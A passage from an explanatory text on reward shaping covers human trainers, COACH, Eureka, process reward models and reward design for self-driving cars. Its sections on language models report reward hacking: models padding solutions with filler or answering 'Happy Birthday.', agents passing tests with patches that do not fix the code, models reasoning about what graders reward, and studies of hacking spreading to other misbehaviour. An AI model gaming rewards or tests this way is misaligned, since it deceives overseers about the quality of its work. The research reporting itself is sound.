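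Isolated ratings can't show whether people withdraw early rewards as the dog improves, as an animal trainer would. So Ho and colleagues had other participants train one dog over several simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, walked the correct route perfectly for some days and then walked the loop.

| Experience before the loop | Participants | Average total reward for the loop |
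|---|---|---|
| Single steps by different dogs | 39 | 1.20 |
| One dog, two perfect days | 37 | 0.67 |
| One dog, seven perfect days | 41 | 0.19 |

The last figure is not clearly different from zero. People do phase out the dog's rewards, but slowly. Even after seven perfect days, they still gave clearly positive rewards for the correct steps along the path. These dogs also never went round the loop until the last days, so the participants had little reason to worry about it.

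A trainer might change her rewards once she sees a learner exploit them. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran a third series of experiments in which participants trained learning programs presented as dogs or preschool children. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) reports that, in experiments on such a grid, people failed to teach simple reward-maximising learners to follow the trail to the goal, because the learners often found reward loops. The participants in the dog experiments came from an online marketplace for small jobs, so professional animal trainers might do better.

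### Reading praise as information

If people use rewards as messages, a program can try to work out what they mean. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that considers every policy the trainer might have in mind and asks how likely her feedback would be under each. By Bayes' rule,

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | policy) × P(policy)

where the last term is how likely the policy seemed beforehand. Suppose a trainer praises right actions and scolds wrong ones, but makes a mistake one time in ten. If the learner at first considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, one praise makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is right. A second makes them 81 to 1. More praise makes the learner more certain, but it doesn't give it a reason to go back and repeat the step.

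This approach can also use silence, which an ordinary learner would count as a reward of 0. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed two algorithms that take the trainer's teaching strategy into account, because people mean different things by giving no feedback. Suppose a trainer praises 80 per cent of right actions, scolds 40 per cent of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing. She is silent after 20 per cent of right actions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Silence is therefore three times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, which suggests the action was wrong. If a trainer scolds nearly every mistake but rarely praises, silence suggests the action was right.

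MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that feedback also depends on how the learner has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, they report that people judged the same mediocre performance by a virtual dog more favourably if the dog had previously been worse than if it had previously been better. They therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage,

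A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) and V(s) are the values of the action and the state under the current policy. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does.

For example, suppose turning left at a junction is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0.5. If the learner turns left half the time, V is 0.75, so turning left has an advantage of 0.25 and turning right has an advantage of −0.25. Once it turns left 90 per cent of the time, V is 0.95, and the advantages fall to 0.05 and −0.45. A trainer who gave feedback like this would praise the correct turn less and criticise the wrong one more as the learner improved.

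Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the policy after each piece of feedback f by

Δθ = αf∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy π, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these adjustments improve the return on the task the trainer has in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours.

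COACH doesn't add up the trainer's feedback, so repeating a loop to collect more of it brings no benefit. Even a program that did add it up would gain nothing from a loop beyond the task rewards if the feedback exactly equaled the advantage. The advantage is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task reward plus potential-based shaping with V as the potential.

Real trainers only approximate this. Once a learner always acts correctly, the advantage of each correct step is zero, yet the people in the dog experiments kept praising correct steps. This does little harm in COACH, because praise can't raise the probability of an action the learner already always takes. But neither TAMER nor COACH can supply information that the trainer leaves out. If she praises every step on the path equally, the program has no basis for choosing the direction of the house.

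### Reward functions written by a language model

A person can watch only a few attempts, while a robot in a simulator may need millions. Researchers have therefore started using language models to write reward functions that a program can evaluate at every step. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 then wrote 16 candidate reward functions as code.

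Eureka trains a policy with each candidate and measures how well the policy does the task. It then gives GPT-4 the best candidate and a summary of its training, including how each part of the reward changed over time. If one part stayed flat, the agent may have been unable to influence it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. GPT-4 then writes another 16 candidates, and the cycle runs five times, for a total of 80 training runs.

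These rewards led to better performance than rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The results showed in 2023 that a language model could take over much of the trial and error of writing rewards, at least where a simulator makes 80 training runs practical.

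Eureka's rewards don't have to be potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy. Eureka guards against this by ranking candidate rewards on a separate measure of task performance. If a reward teaches a robot to circle in front of its goal, the robot performs badly and the reward ranks below other candidates. But people have to supply this measure and may get it wrong, as with the fitness function of Singh and colleagues. A good score also shows only that one learner did well after a certain amount of training. A stronger learner might still find a loop that exploits the winning reward.

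### Rewards that are useful only for a while

The best reward may also change during training. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods for usually treating the quality of a reward as independent of the learner. A reward for nearly completing a task can't guide a beginner that never gets that far, while a reward for rough progress may hold back a learner that already makes such progress.

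Their method compares a few candidate rewards at several points in training. At each point, it copies the learner, trains each copy briefly with a different reward and measures them all by the same standard of success. Since the copies start with the same policy and experience, any consistent difference between them should come from the rewards. If the same reward does best every time, the designer uses it throughout. If one does best early and another later, she switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, she doesn't switch.

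Wu and colleagues tested this mainly on a simulated robot arm that works on a cabinet, using three human-written rewards. Early comparisons were unreliable or favoured the reward for rough progress, and later ones favoured a reward closer to the task itself. The table shows averages over eight runs. The right-hand column matters because a policy can succeed for a while and then get worse.

| Rewards used in training | Best success score | Final success score |
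|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward from the start, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Early reward, then the later one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same, but switching after twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Early reward, then the later one with potential-based shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The extra training in the second row, which uses as much computation as the comparisons, closes most of the gap in the best score but none in the final score. The benefit also depends on switching at the right time. In the last row, the researchers tried to smooth the switch by using the learner's value estimates from just before it as potentials. These potentials can't change the optimal policy, but the learned policies scored worse than with an abrupt switch, perhaps because the estimates were still poor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement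 Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists as an unresolved problem how the speed at which rewards adapt relates to the learner's stability.

The evidence for rewards written by language models is weaker. Starting with the early reward raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of these rewards, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. For the second set, the paper gives the score of the schedule chosen in advance as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. Every version failed on a block-stacking task, so there was nothing to compare.

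Switching lets the designer withdraw a reward once it is no longer needed, as an animal trainer does. But switching doesn't correct the reward that remains at the end, and the brief comparisons may miss a reward loop that the copies have not yet found.

### A potential made from pictures

A designer can avoid this danger by using a model's judgements as a potential instead of a reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a vision-language model pairs of pictures from a robot's own attempts and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer", and asked which picture was closer to the goal.

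A separate neural network learns from these answers to give each picture a score u. It assumes that the model prefers picture i to picture j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

so a score that is higher by 1 corresponds to a preference of about 73 per cent. The network's scores are then squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9 to give the potential, with 0 for final states. The upper limit is below the task reward of 1, so that reaching the goal still earns a positive reward after shaping. As the robot reaches new situations, the vision-language model compares more pictures and the network updates the potentials.

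Suppose the model misjudges a picture of the arm hovering near a drawer, and the network gives the picture 0.8. If the robot received this number as a reward at every step, hovering forever would have a return of 80 at γ = 0.99. If the number were used as a potential instead, each step of hovering would give a reward of −0.008.

Müller and Kudenko compared the two uses on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs for each method. For the direct use, they added the task reward to the learned reward from an earlier method, RL-VLM-F. They also measured how often the vision-language model's preferences were correct. Always choosing the same side would be correct 49.5 per cent of the time.

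| Task | Correct preferences | Scores used as a potential | Scores used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 55% | Faster than the task reward alone | Similar gain |
| Press a button | 59% | Faster, even than a hand-written reward | Interfered with learning |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Faster | Similar gain |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
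| Open a drawer or a door | 48% | Slightly faster | No protection from wrong preferences |

With the burner, a model that was right 70 per cent of the time was not accurate enough to provide the reward directly. The comparison is a little unfair to RL-VLM-F, which was designed for tasks that have no task reward. Müller and Kudenko's guarantee requires a correct task reward.

For a harsher test of the protection against reward hacking, they replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agents learned to earn the task reward. They at first did worse than agents without shaping but later overtook them. The researchers suggest that even misleading potentials made the agents explore more.

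This makes it harder to tell how much of the speedup comes from the model's knowledge. In the door test, accuracy began to help at 60 per cent, but the model reached only 55 per cent on the window and 59 per cent on the button. Some of the gain on those tasks may have come from extra exploration, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks and the errors differ. On the four tasks with a window, button, drawer or door, the model chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time. Because the pictures came in random order, much of this bias would cancel out over many pairs.

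### Learning how much weight to give a reward

A designer who already has a shaping reward, whoever wrote it, can also let the program learn where to use it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping reward f by a weight z that can differ for every state and action:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a)

The program alternates between improving its policy using r′, with the weights held fixed, and adjusting the weights to increase the task reward r that the resulting policy earns. A bonus's weight goes up if the action it encourages leads to more task reward. It goes down, and can become negative, if the action leads to less.

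A negative weight can make a consistently wrong reward useful. Suppose a cart earns a bonus of 0.1 for moving away from the side its pole is leaning towards. A weight of −1 turns that bonus into a penalty of 0.1 for the same mistake. Hu and colleagues report that in pole balancing and simulated robot tasks, their algorithms made full use of helpful rewards, ignored unhelpful ones and, in some tests, made harmful ones helpful.

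The difficult step is calculating how a small change in the weights will change the policy, because the policy results from a long period of learning. Hu and colleagues use three approximations. In the easiest to follow, they consider only the last adjustment to the policy, and calculate how a different weight would have changed it and whether that change would have brought more task reward. Such approximations can improve a poor shaping reward, but they don't guarantee that the final policy is optimal for the task.

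The program also needs some task reward to learn the weights. In Hu and colleagues' pole-balancing task, it receives −1 whenever the pole falls, so even an untrained program soon gets information about which bonuses help. In the task of 20 choices between left and right, nearly every early attempt earns 0 whatever the weights are. The program can't distinguish good bonuses from bad ones until it has succeeded at least once, so it depends on its initial weights until then.

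## What happens when the steps of a language model's work are rewarded?

A language model may write 50 lines of working before it answers a maths problem. If the training program checks only the answer, the reward does not show which lines helped. Researchers have therefore trained separate models to score each step. These scores work well for picking the best of several finished answers. But when researchers used them as training rewards, some models learned to pad their answers with easy steps or to avoid the problem altogether.

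### A response as an episode

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to a language model. The state is the user's request plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token is added to the end of the text, so the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. An episode is one response, and the reward is usually 0 until the response ends.

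Researchers who score reasoning treat a whole step, such as a line of algebra, as one action. For an agent, an action can also be a tool call, such as running a program or searching the web, and the result becomes part of the state. An outcome reward is based on the finished work, for instance on whether the answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests, while a process reward is based on a single step.

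For language models, the discount factor is usually 1, because responses have a limited length. In the ring of four states, a low discount factor made leaving better than continuing to circle. A discount factor of 1 gives no such incentive to finish early, so if each extra step earns a reward, only the length limit stops the model from collecting more rewards.

### Who scores the steps?

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example when two errors cancel out. A reward for the final answer then reinforces both errors. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on the steps with feedback on final answers alone, using primary-school maths problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many right answers with less labelling. But to get correct reasoning, they needed feedback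 on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Among solutions with the right answer, they reduced the share with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected step labels on a much larger scale at OpenAI. People read 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems and gave about 800,000 labels, marking each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopping at the first mistake. The researchers then trained a language model, called a process reward model, to predict after each step the probability that the step was correct.

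The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so three steps at 0.9 each give 0.73. For each of 500 test problems, another model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the process reward model picked the one with the highest score. Its pick had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. An outcome reward model, trained to predict only whether the final answer was right, did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison of models trained on identical solutions, and scoring the steps again gave better results.

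Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to rank finished solutions, and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Success at ranking doesn't guarantee success in training, because training changes what the language model writes. Suppose one solution in 10,000 is wrong but gets a top score from the process reward model. Someone who ranks 100 solutions per problem will meet such a solution on about 1 problem in 100. A training run with 500 rounds of 512 responses will meet about 26 of them, and each time it will make similar responses more likely.

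Human labels are expensive, so researchers also label steps automatically. They take a solution up to a given step and have a model finish it several times. If the continuations often reach the right answer, the step was probably sound. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) reports that these labels correlate strongly with human ones. Yang and colleagues cite later work that found the automatic labels were often inferior and combined them with other judgements to improve their quality.

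Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. Such labels can be wrong. Suppose a step contains an error, but each continuation has a 20 per cent chance of recovering from it. The step will be labelled correct about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). On a hard problem, where continuations succeed only 5 per cent of the time even after a perfect step, that step will be labelled incorrect about 66 per cent of the time. Filler, such as restating the question, also counts as correct because it does not harm the continuations.

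### Ten steps of filler

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to both sound steps and filler, and 0.1 to an error. If the training program adds up the scores, a correct solution in three steps gets 2.7, while a wrong solution with ten steps of filler and one error gets 9.1.

Adding an outcome reward may not reverse this. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. With those weights, the correct solution would get 7.7, still less than 9.1. A model could get 16.7 by solving the problem and padding the solution, but padding is much easier to learn than mathematics, and six steps of filler add more reward than a right answer does.

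Gao and colleagues saw models learn to pad their responses, which grew longer during training and contained more steps, many of them meaningless. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, one model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and later produced single words and an emoji. Even the word "nothing" added 0.13 to the total return, which was 146 for the whole response.

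Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step discourages filler only if the penalty is larger than the reward for a filler step. With a penalty of 0.5, a filler step scored at 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total. Gao and colleagues found that artificially padded solutions could still score higher than the originals under this kind of penalty.

Instead, they proposed two ways of changing the scores. Let sₖ be the score of step k. The first method, Clip, chooses a threshold η and gives the step

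rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

so a good step earns nothing and a bad step loses something. The other, Delta, gives the step the difference between its own score and the next one:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁

The last step gets no step reward, because the outcome reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the two solutions, before any outcome reward. It also shows the product of the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues used, and the minimum, which is the worst step's score.

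| Rule | Correct solution, three steps | Wrong solution, ten filler steps and one error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Clip, with η = 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With Clip, writing more can lower a model's total step reward but never raise it, so the model is much like the walking robot that received a penalty for every step. The model would have a reason to stop early if the outcome reward didn't give it a reason to continue.

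Delta looks like potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's. The rewards from any step to the end of the solution therefore add up to that step's score, so the total for a whole solution is the first step's score, which the model can influence. As in TAMER, each step gets credit for its own score and none for the scores of later steps, but here it also gets credit for the outcome. A wrong score can still mislead the model, but scores lie between 0 and 1 and a right answer counts for 5, so a score can't outweigh a difference of more than 20 percentage points in the chance of getting the answer right.

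Gao and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and tested it on the same collection of competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used.

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
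| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for raw scores comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because the model got worse after that. Raw scores clearly harmed the model, but corrected scores helped only a little. The best version solved about 43 more problems out of 5,000 than the model trained on right answers alone. The same combination also improved larger models on nearly every measure, so the gain is less likely to be luck. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists both methods as ways to stop models from gaming a reward through repetition.

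### Judging a solution by its worst step

One wrong step is enough to spoil a proof. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that researchers who rank solutions often go by the worst step, while those who train models add up the step scores. They changed the training to use the worst step too. In their method, every step up to and including the worst one gets a return equal to the lowest score in the solution. Later steps get a return of 0 because they can no longer affect the minimum.

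To avoid rewriting their training program, they multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then add up the results as usual. With the setting they used, the padded solution above would get about 0.10 and the correct one 0.9.

One experiment used the labels from Lightman and colleagues to train a process reward model, then used that model to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates, partly because planning the solution scored better than carrying it out, so the model learned to think about the problem without solving it. When the lowest step score was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the model matched the accuracy of one trained on outcomes in about 30 per cent as many updates. This comparison doesn't include the work of producing the hundreds of thousands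 of human labels behind the process reward model.

The model averaged 39.5 on five tests before training, 48.3 after training with outcome rewards and 49.3 with step rewards. A mixture of step rewards on every problem and outcome rewards on a tenth of them reached 53.3. However, almost all of the mixture's lead over outcome rewards comes from one contest, where it scored 82.5 instead of 60. On the other four tests, the lead averages 0.6 points. Two other models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points from the mixture, spread more evenly across the tests, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

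Even with the minimum, every model trained on step rewards alone eventually learned to exploit them. After 270 updates, the 7-billion-parameter model's step rewards rose while its accuracy fell sharply. It had started to answer maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows. The minimum doesn't discourage these responses, because an extra step can lower a response's worst score but never raise it. The model therefore gains nothing by padding its response or by attempting the hard part of a problem. The mixture prevented this exploitation because it also rewarded correct final answers, which these responses don't contain.

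Small details of the reward calculation can matter just as much. In another version, Cheng and colleagues compared each response's scores with an average that penalised responses for having many steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

The theory of potential-based shaping explains what goes wrong when step scores are summed. A text only grows, so each state can be reached in only one way, and its potential can be defined as the sum of the scores so far. Each step then earns the new potential minus the old one, which is the right formula for a discount factor of 1. But the potential should drop to 0 when the response ends, and the training program never subtracts it. The padded solution therefore keeps its 9.1 and the correct one its 2.7, just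 as an agent kept the potential of whichever exit it used to leave a room.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) also starts from potentials, but uses an estimate of the chance of eventually getting the right answer. The reward for a step is the change in this chance. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem before it writes anything, the reward for its first step is how far that step raises or lowers the chance from 20 per cent.

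| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Useful idea | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Ten steps of filler | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 |

The rewards add up to −0.2. If the model had made another useful step instead of the error and then given the right answer, the total would have been +0.8. The intermediate chances cancel as potentials do, so the total is always the outcome (1 or 0) minus the chance at the start. Padding therefore doesn't change the total, and a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

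A reward that cancels in this way may also teach the model very little. If the training program credits each step with all the rewards that follow, the rewards from any given state add up to the outcome minus the current chance of success. That chance is the same whichever step the model writes next, so the model favours the same steps as it would with the outcome reward alone, though perhaps with less noise.

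Setlur and colleagues avoid this in two ways. In training, they add only a step's own progress to its expected outcome, not the progress of later steps. They also measure progress with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. They note that measuring progress with the model being trained would produce the same update as outcome rewards alone.

Suppose the model in training gets the right answer 30 per cent of the time after step A and 25 per cent after step B. The prover's chance of success doesn't change after A but rises by 0.2 after B. If the two measures are weighted equally, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.45, so training favours B, although A currently leads to more right answers. This may be a good choice if the model can learn to continue from B as the prover does. Otherwise, the progress reward has made the model worse. The theorem about potentials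 doesn't apply here, because the rewards no longer all cancel.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Measured progress is close to zero if the prover is so weak that it fails after every step, or so strong that it succeeds even after a bad one. A convenient prover is the model itself, given K attempts and counted as successful if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table compares a good step, after which a single attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, with a poor one, after which it succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

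| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 27 points |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 54 points |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train, as long as it distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

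Researchers tested progress rewards on Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with outcome reward models, training with progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent and needed only a sixth to a fifth as many samples. Using the same scores to guide a search for answers, without further training, raised accuracy by more than 8 per cent and made the search 1.5 to 5 times as efficient. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 per cent. A designer must still spend computing time on all the prover's attempts before gaining these savings.

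### Why some designers reward only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with rewards for verifiably correct answers. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. They also cite DeepSeek on the risk of reward hacking when a neural network generates the rewards. The later results from summed scores support that concern, but those from progress rewards suggest that the risk depends on how the designer uses the scores.

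An answer key takes little work to make, and a wrong number won't match it, however persuasive the model's reasoning is. A process reward model takes more work to build, and it can become unreliable as training moves the language model towards responses that the reward model's labels never covered. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining it repeatedly alongside the language model, which would add to the work. Outcome rewards are also not very sparse if the language model already solves a fair share of the problems. Rewarding intermediate steps helped so much in the 20-choice task because an untrained learner succeeded only once in a million attempts.

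Rewarding separate turns is more useful when an agent makes dozens of tool calls before anyone checks its work. But labelling those turns by continuation takes a lot of computation. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns to repair a program. Labelling that single attempt with eight continuations after every turn, each running to the fiftieth turn, would take 8 × (49 + 48 + … + 1), or 9,800, further turns. The designer must also be able to restore the situation after each turn, which is possible for files she has copied but not for an email the agent has sent.

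Tool calls also reintroduce randomness. A web search may return a useful page one day and nothing the next, so the change in the agent's probability of success reflects luck as well as the quality of the search. The maths experiments don't have this complication, so their results may not carry over to agents that use tools.

A designer can also give the agent a signal at each turn without adding a reward. If the agent learns to estimate the value of each state, it can compare its estimates before and after a turn, as the agent in the row of five cells did after each move. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all current methods for language models wait for the full return instead, although some researchers argue that learned value estimates help with long tasks.

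With or without estimates, a reward for each turn needs the same care as in the maths examples. If an agent earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass and loses nothing when the test fails again, it can keep collecting reward by breaking and repairing the same line of code. Subtracting 0.1 for each new failure removes the gain from this cycle, but the agent can still earn reward for a test that it passes without repairing the program.

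### Outcome rewards are hacked too

An outcome reward depends only on the model's final answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. These responses earned the reward, so training reinforced the repetition, and the model's accuracy collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such responses no reward, but the model began producing forms of repetition that their detector missed.

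Checking a program is harder than checking a number, because a test suite runs the program on a limited set of cases, and a patch can pass all of them without solving the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often this is possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, by having a language model look for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. A test suite that is good enough for training one model may therefore be too weak for a newer one. After repairs, a language model acting as a judge reported that seven of the faulty tasks had been fixed, but only one had been.

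Process rewards based on continuations can't correct a faulty test, because they measure the chance of passing it. If an agent rewrites the test file so that every program passes, its chance of passing may rise from 0.1 to 1, and the step earns +0.9. A person labelling the steps would probably mark this one as bad.

Training a model to have good values doesn't necessarily prevent it from hacking tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b character training, which is meant to instil principles, and then used reinforcement learning to train them on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They measured hacking with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an honest solution can't pass. The models with character training still learned to hack.

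OpenAI describes a broader form of this problem, which it calls reward-seeking, where a model acts on its estimate of what its grader will reward, regardless of what its designers intended. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

Researchers still dispute how far such habits spread beyond the tasks in which models learn them. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained models in the coding environments it used for its own products. Models that learned to hack their rewards there also began to misbehave in other ways.

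An August 2026 Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues found a narrower effect. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, where many tasks were faulty or impossible and cheating was rewarded. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on benchmarks. It also chose to hack in a replica of the situation in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

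The model did do such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The grader may have controlled the model's behaviour as the stripes on the wall may have controlled Agnes's jumping. The blog's author suggests that the model saw cheating as a way to pass a test, and so had no reason to behave badly elsewhere. This is a guess, and doesn't explain why the models in the 2025 study reacted differently. In the 2026 study, whether the model refused a harmful request could depend on whether the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

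## How can a designer tell that a shaped reward is distorting behaviour?

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers also watched 30 people with training in the field, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward for a very small task.

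### Fed, thirsty or neither

The task was a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible fed. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

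The plain task reward, 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise, was enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped it. Of all participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one layout. Success depended on the distance between food and water, with 83 per cent of the rewards working when the two were in neighbouring corners but only 47 per cent when they were as far apart as possible.

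One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, the agent can walk there, eat for about 10 steps until it gets thirsty, and walk back. This earns about 0.7 per step, so it should go and eat. If the food is 9 steps away, even a successful trip earns only about 0.5 per step, and the agent gets thirsty before it arrives on roughly six trips in ten, so it should stay at the water and go hungry.

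The participants' remarks suggest how this happened. While they worked, 83 per cent mentioned ranking the states from best to worst, but only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. These participants knew how the algorithms work, yet they made much the same mistake as people who trained virtual dogs.

Booth and colleagues also asked whether people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This count is rather generous, because one algorithm was enough and "better" meant about four more fed steps per episode.

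Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlations between rankings from different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The experiments covered only one task, but they show that training an agent well in one set-up is weak evidence that a reward is good.

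### A crash worth 501 points

Self-driving cars are a harder case, because designers must combine progress, safety, comfort and the law in one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning, 10 of them in detail, and develops eight sanity checks for rewards. Four of the checks identify definite faults: shaping that isn't guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour, a worse drive that scores higher than a better one, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a learner can find. The other four warn of possible problems, such as a reward that leaves out an outcome people care about or counts one twice.

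They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. They studied eight of these in detail, and none of the eight described its shaping reward separately from its task reward.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used a reward of 1 for each metre of progress, plus a little for gaining speed. It subtracted 0.00002 for total damage to the car and 2 for leaving the lane completely. On a one-kilometre route, this gives roughly these totals.

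| Drive | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 |
| Crashes after 500 metres | 501 |
| Reaches the destination | 1,003 |

Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. The totals depend on assumptions about speeds and routes, and one of the seven came from a racing game, where a crash matters less. In the CARLA example, reaching the destination still earned the most, so a perfect driver would have no reason to crash, but a program certain to crash would score higher by setting off than by staying parked.

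A penalty of 1,000 for crashing would put the two drives in the right order, since the crash would then total −499. It would hardly make the car safe. If p is the chance of arriving, driving beats parking when

1,003p − 499(1 − p) > 0

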